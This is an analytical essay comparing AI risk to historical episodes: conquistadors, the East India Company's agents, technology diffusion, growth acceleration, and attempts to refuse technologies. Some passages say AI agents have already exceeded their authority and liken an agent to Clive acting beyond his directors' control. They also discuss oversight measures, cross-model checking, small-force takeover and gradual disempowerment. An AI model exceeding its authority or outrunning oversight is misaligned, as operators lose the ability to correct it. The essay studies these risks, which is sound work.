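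Koch and colleagues reached the starting figure by gathering 119 published estimates for seven regions, adding them up in every possible combination, and taking the median. Half of the combinations fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The corresponding range for the share who died is 87% to 92%. The true figures could lie outside these ranges, because the ranges mostly reflect how much scholars disagree and the estimates were not weighted by quality. Other scholars' totals for 1492 include about 40 million and 112 million.

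The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a 2010 television series that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. That warning wasn't about AI, but in a 2014 article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, he compared advanced AI to aliens who had announced that they would arrive in a few decades, and complained that people were doing little to prepare.

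The Columbus analogy is a fair warning about how much harm, including unplanned harm, contact with a more powerful newcomer can do. But it is a poor guide to how AI would cause harm, because much of the harm after Columbus came from disease, which software doesn't carry. The nearest counterpart would be a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. Barnett suggested investigating that danger directly, which makes more sense than treating smallpox as evidence that small advantages are enough for conquest.

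### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his examples. Three great conquerors came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. Before he had heard of Albuquerque, he also expected to find a third case, and he found one when he looked. This is some evidence against cherry-picking, but a search for successful conquerors can't show how many others failed. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

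Some failures were more serious. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto led some 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539 and conquered nothing. Spaniards twice failed to subdue Yucatán before gaining a lasting foothold there in the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In 1521, a Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese near Guangzhou.

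Suppose 30 expeditions set out and each has a 5% chance of a spectacular conquest. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Historians will write about the winner, and readers may conclude that a small force has a good chance, even though each expedition had a 95% chance of failing.

Kokotajlo's more modest claim is that such conquests are possible. One example is enough to show this, however the cases were selected, and Mexico is one, provided that the description includes the allies and the epidemic. Selection does matter for estimating how likely a similar AI takeover is, which would require a list of attempts made with comparable advantages, including the failures. Even then, the attempts would not be independent, because later conquistadors learned from earlier ones.

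### The East India Company and its agents

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. Economists call this kind of difficulty a principal–agent problem. A principal wants an agent to act on their behalf, but the agent may have other aims, and the principal can't fully observe what the agent does.

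The English East India Company, founded in 1600, had this problem on a large scale. A letter from its directors in London took around six months to reach India by sail, and they could wait a year or more for a reply, so they had to leave important decisions to employees in Asia. The directors also paid low salaries and let employees trade on their own account, which gave the employees private reasons to use the Company's power.

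In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive, who recovered it early the next year. Clive then conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive's 3,000 or so soldiers, most of them Indian, faced an army of perhaps 50,000, but much of it stood aside as Mir Jafar had agreed. Mir Jafar became ruler and rewarded the British lavishly, with £234,000 going to Clive alone. In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it became a territorial ruler as well as a trader.

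Clive's instructions from Madras allowed him to seek allies among the ruler's enemies, and Company officials in Bengal supported the plot. The directors generally preferred trade to expensive wars, but they also wanted the new revenue. By the time they could respond, opposing the plot would have meant undoing a change from which the Company expected to profit.

Parliament found such conduct hard to stop even when it openly objected. An Act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, fought a series of wars there anyway. London replaced him in 1805 but kept most of the territory. But the sociologist Emily Erikson argues that some independent action also helped the Company, because captains who used its ships for private trade discovered new markets and connected ports.

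### Clive and the AI agent

People who use AI agents can end up in the directors' position if they give an agent a broad goal, wide permissions and little supervision. They may even judge its work from the agent's own report. AI agents have already exceeded their authority, including in 2026.

The longer a correction takes to arrive, the more an agent can do in the meantime. Clive retook Calcutta, made his alliance, won a battle and installed a new ruler in about six months, roughly the time one letter took to reach London. An AI agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions between hourly checks, even though its operator could send it a message in less than a second.

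But an AI operator can usually choose to supervise more closely, whereas the directors could not shorten the voyage. The operator can require approval before the agent spends money, log everything it does, and cut off its access at once. Developers can also test an agent before they release it, which the directors could not do with Clive.

In other respects the directors were better off than AI developers. They understood what their employees wanted, which was usually to get rich and come home. A man who hoped to buy an English estate and a seat in Parliament had reason to care what people in England thought of him. The Company could recall him, and Parliament could investigate or try him. Parliament examined Clive's fortune in 1772–73 but declined to condemn him. It also impeached Warren Hastings, a former governor-general, who was acquitted after a trial that lasted from 1788 to 1795. These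 were weak deterrents, but they gave officials something to fear. Developers know much less about what an AI agent will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. A court can punish the company that built or used the agent, but nobody knows how to make the agent itself fear a trial.

Company officials in India also watched one another. They sat on councils together, quarrelled, and wrote to London to complain about their colleagues. An operator can likewise have one AI agent check another's work, but two copies of the same model may share a flaw and miss the same mistake, so a different model or a person is a safer checker.

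## Is AI changing things faster than past transitions did?

Clive acted faster than his directors could correct him, and many people fear that AI as a whole will move too fast for the people and laws meant to govern it. Whether that is happening depends on which of three speeds one measures.

- Capability: how fast the technology itself gets better.
- Diffusion: how fast it spreads from its first use to general use.
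- Adjustment: how fast laws, schools, firms and customs change to cope with it.

People often confuse how fast AI's capabilities improve, how fast its use spreads, and how fast institutions can respond. A model passing a harder test than last year's is evidence about capability, and a survey of firms is evidence about adoption, but neither shows how long a parliament needs to write a good law.

### Farming: about a kilometre a year

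Farming began to spread from the Near East into Europe about 9,000 years ago. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, took radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites and compared each site's age with its distance from likely places of origin. The relationship was roughly linear, which implies that farming spread at a fairly steady 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. It took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

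A simple model from population biology, the wave of advance, explains why the speed was steady. It gives the speed c of the farming frontier as

c = 2√(rD)

Here r is the rate at which a small farming population grows, and D is its mobility, a measure of how far people settle from where they were born. The formula comes from assuming that farmers start in one place and have plenty of room. After t years, their numbers have grown by a factor of e^(rt), while random movement has thinned them out at distance x by a factor of about e^(−x²/4Dt). The two effects balance where rt = x²/4Dt, or x = 2√(rD) × t, so the frontier moves the same distance every year.

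If the population grows 3% a year (r = 0.03) and D = 15 km² a year, which means that people typically settle about 39 km from their birthplace over a 25-year generation, then c = 2√(0.03 × 15), or about 1.3 km a year. This is at the top of the archaeological range. The formula tends to overestimate the speed because it assumes that people can move from birth. Pinhasi and colleagues use a version in which children first grow up with their parents, which divides the speed by 1 + rT/2, where T is the length of a generation in years. If T is 32, the speed in this example falls to about 0.9 km a year. Over realistic values, the corrected model gives 0.6 to 1.1 km a year.

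The agreement suggests that much of the spread came from farmers moving, rather than from hunter-gatherers copying them. But the speed varied widely between regions. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, mapped local speeds and found that farming spread more slowly in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea. He thinks that hunter-gatherers there took up farming from their neighbours, with few farmers moving in. Copying isn't always slow, though. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* puts the speed in southern Africa at 1.4 to 3.3 km a year, and attributes most of it to people learning from one another.

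A change that is slow on average can still be sudden for the people it reaches. Farmers advancing 1 km a year would cross a hunting territory 30 km wide in about 30 years, so one generation could lose its land even though the whole continent took 3,000 years to change.

### Printing: fast diffusion of a machine that hardly changed

The printing press spread much faster than farming, whose frontier moved about 50 km in 50 years. Starting from Mainz in about 1450, presses reached some 250 European towns by 1500. That is about eight doublings, or one about every six years.

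By 1500, according to Daily Maverick, these presses had produced perhaps 20 million volumes for a continent of around 70 million people, and output rose roughly tenfold over the next century. The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden put the 1500 figure nearer 13 million. Either number is large for a continent where most people could not read. Printing spread more slowly in some places than in others. In the Ottoman Empire, the first press to print Turkish books in Arabic script did not open until the 1720s.

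The capability of the press, by contrast, hardly improved, and according to the same column, the machine kept essentially the same form for 350 years. People were also slow to adjust, and England had no copyright statute until 1710. But the press that lawmakers were regulating by then was still much the same as when they were born.

### Adoption lags since the Industrial Revolution

Economists have measured the spread of later technologies more systematically. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

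They could rarely look up the date of first use, so they inferred it from the curve of later use. A technology's use rises steeply just after a country adopts it, then levels off towards a steadier trend. How sharply the curve bends therefore indicates how long ago the country started.

The average conceals a very wide spread. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), which had an average of 47 years, gives a standard deviation of 39. More than half of the variation came from differences between technologies, and less than a fifth from differences between countries. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post on a related paper, lists some of the extremes:

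| Technology | Date used for its invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 29 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies and finds an average lag of 42 years. The more recent *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds newer digital and energy technologies and reports that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000.

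Some of this decline may appear only because the data end too early to capture long lags. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a measured lag of 50 years, and countries that haven't adopted it may drop out of the calculation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Comin and Hobijn find that lags shrank throughout the two centuries, including long before computers.

The adoption lag also measures only when a technology arrives, not how widely it is used. A country can have a few telephones for decades before most people use one. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. That gap has widened over time for older technologies, though it may be closing for the newest. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot on the day of its release, so AI's adoption lag is close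 to zero in most countries, but we can infer very little from that about how much AI is used there.

### Does history itself predict acceleration?

If each big change came faster than the one before, perhaps people should expect the next one to come faster still, whatever technology brings it. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument using world product, the total value of everything people produce. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the last two million years as three modes of growth, in each of which the economy doubled at a regular pace. It adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The doubling times below come from the version dated May 2000.

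| Mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The last doubling time is shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy was actually taking to double, because in this model the shift to industry was still under way.

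Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will bring a speed-up similar to past ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He suggests that computers able to replace most human labour might make such growth possible, and expects the shift within about a century if the pattern holds.

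The precision is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which adds up four separate growth processes. It matched the data almost as well, but its next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that nobody can be very sure of patterns at such large scales, but thinks it would be crazy to ignore them.

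Other researchers prefer a smooth curve to a series of steps. In the hyperbolic model, the economy y grows according to

dy/dt = ay^(1+b), with b > 0

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of ay^b. If b were zero, growth would be exponential, with a constant doubling time. When b is above zero, the economy grows faster as it gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200 years. In general, an economy starting at size y₀ becomes infinite in the model after 1/(aby₀^b) years.

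No real economy can grow to infinity in a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve that does this to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), applied a version of the model with random shocks to data on world product since 10,000 BCE. He estimated b at about 0.55, and the model's median date for world product to become infinite was 2047. He takes this as a sign that a system that speeds up as it grows is unstable and could collapse as well as boom. The economy grew faster in the 19th century than the model predicted, and it has grown more slowly than predicted since 1990.

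### Poor data and few transitions

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support a hyperbolic growth curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he traces widely used population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological data he examined fit a hyperbolic curve poorly. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this could just as well have been a one-off transition as part of a much older trend.

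In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that population estimates for the year 1 are too uncertain to show whether growth was speeding up before 1500. But he thought that discarding them mostly leaves people with their earlier beliefs. The data since 1500 are much better and show growth accelerating. A model with separate steps also needs more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

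In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Roodman still found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are in the past.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about forecasting. Even if the ancient figures were perfect, Hanson would have only two transitions between modes of economic growth to generalise from, or three if animal brains count as an earlier mode, and that is too few for a reliable forecast. His critique removes a reason to expect an explosion, but an explosion is still possible. The historian Ian Morris, who has built his own index of social development, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that extending recent trends for a century implies about four times as much change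 in that century as there has been since the ice age. He also stressed that development has stagnated or fallen for centuries at a time.

A more specific argument for acceleration depends on whether AI can substitute for workers, not on data about ancient economies. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, standard economic models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for workers, because output can then be used to build more machines, which produce more output.

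World product is a poor measure of the three speeds because it combines them. An invention adds nothing to output until people use it, and it can then keep adding to output for decades as it spreads.

### AI's capability

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A system's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

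METR's time horizon estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is a little under eight doublings in 35 months, or one about every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time nearer four months.

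A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace someone for a working day. Most of the tasks also have clear goals and definite scoring, unlike much office work, where people have to find out what a client wants or remember what happened last month. And METR is running out of hard tasks. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, then warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above that length. The doubling time is therefore good evidence of very fast progress at software through early 2026, but weaker evidence about other work and about what has happened since.

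This is hard to compare with earlier technologies, because time horizon isn't a measure that applies to a printing press. But none of the historical cases in this section involves a comparable run of improvement in the technology itself. Gutenberg's press barely improved in three centuries, and steam engines took about 70 years to get from Thomas Newcomen's mine pump of 1712 to James Watt's engines that could turn factory machinery.

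### AI's diffusion

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. It first asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms using it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The Bureau later asked about AI used in any business function, so the older and newer figures can't be compared directly. The share on this broader question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

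At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. If AI follows the simplest such curve and eventually reaches every firm, the same two figures give an estimate of just under three and a half years. Two data points are too few to fit any curve reliably, so these estimates only suggest that the wait is likely to be years rather than months or decades.

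The survey also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A bakery whose owner asked a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as a software company whose agents write most of its code. But most American firms are small, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher than the share of firms that use it.

If half of firms adopted AI within about five years, that would be quick compared with electricity or the steam engine, but still far slower than the growth in AI capability. In the eight months when the share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth, a time horizon that doubled every four months would have quadrupled.

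### A century in a decade, or decades of diffusion

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They base this on growth in the amount of thinking available for research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster, as computing power increases and models become more efficient.

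AI's contribution to research could start to matter quite suddenly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI now does a thousandth as much useful research as all human researchers together, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. After one year it would do 2.5% as much as people do now, which hardly anybody would notice. After two years it would do 62% as much, and after three, nearly 16 times as much.

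MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries of the century after 1925 had all arrived within ten years, while people still thought and made decisions at their usual speed. On that scale, the nearly seven years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb would shrink to about eight months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of research. If a drug trial takes three years because doctors must wait to see whether patients recover, more thinking won't shorten it much. Research could also get harder as the easier discoveries run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss these limits but expect them to allow a large acceleration. They may be right, but the evidence so far is mainly about AI's capabilities and computing power, and nobody has yet observed a decade of general technological progress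 in a single year.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts a much slower transformation. It treats progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption as separate processes, and argues that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but gained little until they redesigned factory floors that had been laid out around one large steam engine, a process that took about 40 years. The paper also notes that where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or criminal justice, many organisations still rely on simple statistical models that are decades old.

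They are sceptical of claims that people are adopting AI at record speed. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it implied that the technology assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The percentages are out of date, but counting users still doesn't measure how much they use AI, and the Census question has the same weakness.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about diffusion and adjustment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have good evidence about capability, so both pairs could be right. They disagree about what happens once AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent may be able to learn a firm's old software, write the code to connect it to other systems and train the staff. If so, the 40 years that electrification took would be a poor guide to the pace of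 AI adoption. Regulations, liability and mistrust would remain obstacles, and an agent can't remove them by working faster.

The economy can also change rapidly even if average adoption is slow. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano suggested that the economy could accelerate because a small, highly automated part outgrows the rest. If such a sector made up 1% of the economy and doubled every year while the rest did not grow, it would make up half of the economy in less than seven years, even if most existing firms never changed how they worked.

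Some dangers don't depend on how widely AI is used. If a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen, one user with access is enough, even if most hospitals are slow to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore more reassuring about jobs, where the effect depends on how many employers use AI, than about misuse.

### Why history has so little to say about fast capability and slow adjustment

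Advanced AI would be most worrying if capability rose quickly while adjustment stayed slow. Past transitions offer few examples of this.

| Case | Capability | Diffusion | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Slow, over thousands of years | About 1 km a year across Europe | Over many generations |
| Printing | Almost none for 350 years | Some 250 towns in 50 years | Decades to centuries |
| Industrialisation | Steady, over decades | Decades, and over a century for some countries | Decades |
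| Nuclear weapons | Fast, with a bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission | Very slow, with nine states so far | 23 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| AI | Very fast, at least in software | Years, on current figures for US firms | Too early to measure |

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical analogy to advanced AI. Destructive capability increased suddenly, governments needed decades to agree on rules, and people had to live with the danger in the meantime. But it helped that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and a trained AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

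Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that societies eventually absorbed every event on a similar list into new institutions. He expects that they will manage most of AI's effects too, although he allows for extreme risks. This reading of the history is too optimistic. His list includes the contact between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which the surviving states and markets absorbed only after most of the people of the Americas had died. He also gives no weight to how slowly the technology changed in nearly every case, which left even clumsy institutions enough time to catch up.

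He also suggests a more useful test, which is whether labour markets, education systems and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed by it within months. The European Union's AI Act is an early example of how hard it is to adapt law to AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later. Forty months is quick for a law of that size, but even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold over that period.

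Institutions can move much faster than this in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and borders within weeks because of Covid-19. But they could see that people were dying, and public health laws already gave them the power to act. With AI, the evidence may arrive late or remain in dispute, and many of the necessary powers don't exist yet. Past societies usually had time to create such powers after the harm became obvious. Parliament had time to do this with the load line because ships did not become thousands of times more capable between 1876 and 1890.

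## Could past societies steer such changes, and can AI be steered?

When laws and customs can't keep up with a technology, people can also try to slow it down or refuse it. Whether this has ever worked depends partly on what "control" means, and people often confuse two meanings of the word.

- Collective control: a society can choose whether and how a technology spreads.
- Operational control: the technology does what its user wants.

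A society can lack collective control over a technology even when individual operators can control their own machines. Britain had little collective control over steam engines, since any mill owner could buy one, but the engines did what their operators wanted, except when they exploded. Past cases are mostly about collective control because, as Harari points out, ploughs and presses made no decisions of their own. AI raises the problem of collective control and also the problem of getting the system to do what its operators want.

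People who think that societies can refuse a technology often cite Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Ottoman Empire.

### The Ming treasure fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven Chinese expeditions into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. By the official account, the first carried more than 27,000 men, roughly 50 times as many as Cortés took to Mexico. The court stopped sending expeditions after the seventh.

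Each emperor decided whether to continue Zheng He's voyages. The Yongle emperor ordered the first six. His successor suspended them on taking the throne in 1424, the next emperor sent a seventh, and after he died in 1435 nobody sent another. Historians are confident of this sequence but less sure of the reasons. Officials had complained about the cost, and the dynasty had more to fear from the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449. According to a popular story, an official destroyed Zheng He's records in the 1470s so that nobody could repeat the voyages, but the story comes from later accounts.

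No later Ming emperor sent such a fleet, but the court gave up only a state programme, and private seafaring continued. The court had banned private overseas trade before the fleets first sailed, and merchants evaded the ban until the court legalised much of the trade in 1567. Stopping the fleets also carried little risk, since no foreign navy threatened China in the 1430s.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argues that China's political unity allowed one court to end the whole country's expeditions, whereas Columbus, turned down by the king of Portugal, took his plan to Spain. AI development is now more like Europe than Ming China, because a US president who stopped every American AI company would not stop a Chinese one.

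### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the end of the century armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan then largely went back to swords.

The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that unified Japan, brought the main gunsmiths under its control from 1607 and gradually ordered fewer guns, but even in Perrin's account no ruler abolished them. Perrin thought that samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could safely do without it because the islands were hard to invade. He hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to give up nuclear weapons.

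Later research fits his thesis badly. The historian David Howell showed in a 2009 article that villagers kept a great many guns to protect crops from wild animals. Domains, the territories of regional lords, also kept guns and taught gunnery. The decline in military guns has a simpler explanation. After the shogunate crushed a large rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for two centuries, so its armies had little reason to buy weapons. The shogunate did control who could make and own guns, which was a real achievement, but Japan did not give them up.

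Outside competition ended even this restraint. The shogunate had tightly limited contact with Europeans since the 1630s, so it lost little by letting its weapons fall behind. Then Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and American warships arrived in Japan in 1853. The shogunate and the domains rushed to buy and make modern weapons, and by 1868 they were fighting a civil war with rifles.

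### Ottoman printing

The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is poor. Bayezid II is usually said to have banned it in 1485 on pain of death, and Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz found in 2017 that this story rests on European writers and that no Ottoman text of either decree survives. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. The empire had no press for Turkish books in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission in 1727 to open one, for non-religious books only.

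It is therefore unclear whether anyone refused printing. Scribes already supplied readers with books, and Arabic script needs a large and expensive set of type because its letters join and change shape. Müteferrika printed fewer than 20 titles, and after he died in the 1740s his press was nearly idle for decades, which suggests demand was weak.

The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin think the sultans did hold printing back. Rulers relied on religious scholars to tell people to obey, and cheap books would have weakened the scholars' influence. Firearms posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. Both explanations could be partly true. Rivalry with Europe again encouraged adoption, since Müteferrika wanted the empire to learn from the European armies that had beaten it. Printing in Arabic script became common in the 19th century.

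If Coşgel and his colleagues are right, rulers can hold back a technology that threatens their authority while quickly adopting one that helps them fight. A government that acted this way today might restrict chatbots that criticise it and still speed up AI weapons. That would be collective control in a sense, but hardly the kind that people worried about AI hope for. Most of the people affected had no say in any of the three cases.

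### Technologies that people held back

More recent cases are better documented. In her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace disputes the claim that nobody can stop a technology with large rewards. She lists several technologies that people have barely pursued despite having reasons to, including human cloning, genetic modification of babies, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). By her account, American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year.

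Some of this restraint came about without a treaty, as when many countries separately discouraged the genetic engineering of people. China jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for editing the genes of embryos that became babies. Grace also questions whether AI has to be an arms race. If a technology is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it first, a country gains nothing by winning, so its leaders can hold back out of self-interest. This argument only works on leaders who believe AI is that dangerous, which many don't.

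Grace shows that restraint is possible, even when it means giving up a lot. But most of her examples offered their developers only modest profits, or disgusted enough people to make a ban easy. AI offers far more money. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026.

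A promise to refuse a technology is also hard to check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

### Farming, which nobody chose

Nobody chose farming for a whole society. Families made small decisions about food, such as sowing some wild cereals one year. Turning wild wheat and barley into fully domesticated crops probably took a thousand years or more, so the people who began could not have known what they were starting. Villages that grew more food could feed more children, who then needed more fields. A band of hunters that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming or outnumbering it.

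Farmers had good operational control, since they could decide what to sow and when to harvest it. But they lacked collective control, because decisions were spread across thousands of households and no one could speak for all of them.

Some writers talk about AI as if it were equally beyond anyone's choice. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, writes that AI leaves humanity with little control over its own destiny. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to such language because it hides the particular decisions and investments behind AI. People who accept AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and leave that decision to a few technologists.

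O'Sullivan has the better case about building the most advanced models, which takes huge data centres, scarce chips and a great deal of money. Only a few companies can do it, and a government can find them. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, its use spreads more like farming, through many separate decisions that no one can easily reverse. Much of what O'Sullivan says about executives' motives is harder to establish, and a danger can be real even if someone profits from talking about it.

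### How long is "eventually"?

Even if societies rarely refuse a technology, they may learn to govern it. Makrehchi's claim that past disruptions "eventually became governable" is broadly true of the cases he lists, but much can happen in the meantime.

| Change | Harm in the meantime | What curbed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic voyaging | Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto slave ships | Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, though others carried on until the 1860s | Nearly 300 years from the first direct voyages between Africa and the Americas |
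| Mechanised cotton spinning | Young children worked long hours in dangerous mills | An 1833 law barred children under nine from most British textile mills and created inspectors | 62 years from Richard Arkwright's first water-powered mill |
| Nuclear weapons | More than 400 tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout | A 1963 treaty moved most testing underground | 18 years from the first test |

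The technology did not cause all of these harms by itself. Slavery needed buyers and laws as well as ships. Still, each row is a success by Makrehchi's standard because an institution did catch up, even though it was too late for the people who died on the slave ships. He doesn't recommend waiting, and calls for independent audits, staged releases and the ability to shut systems down. But his historical claim is only that governance arrives, not that it arrives before most of the damage.

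Besides asking how fast institutions adapt, he proposes watching how well oversight works. If audits, deliberate attempts to break a system, and incident reports reliably reduce harm, people can still govern AI. If harm grows faster than oversight, they may not be able to.

### Can AI remain a tool under control?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep operational control of AI. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to act. A model might be capable of running a company's accounts, but it can't move money until someone gives it access to the bank account.

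Narayanan and Kapoor think safety doesn't have to depend on a model having exactly the right goals. Engineers already control unreliable machines and software by limiting permissions, monitoring behaviour and adding fail-safes that stop the system when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's work to shift to specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, as factory workers came to supervise machines.

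They also think that companies have reasons to keep control of their AI systems, because a system that misbehaves is bad for business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, with its better safety record, has outlasted rivals such as Cruise. Self-driving cars suit this argument because crashes are public and regulators can withdraw a permit. The argument is weaker for harms that fall on strangers, remain hidden for years, or happen inside a company before it sells anything. A firm under pressure may also decide that a slow human check costs more than the occasional mistake. The East India Company's directors also kept formal authority over their agents, but still accepted profitable conquests.

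### Losing control of obedient machines

Operational control may not be enough, however good it is. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose collective control without any AI system plotting to take it.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy.
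2. They also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, firms and governments need people less, and those that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to those that don't.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

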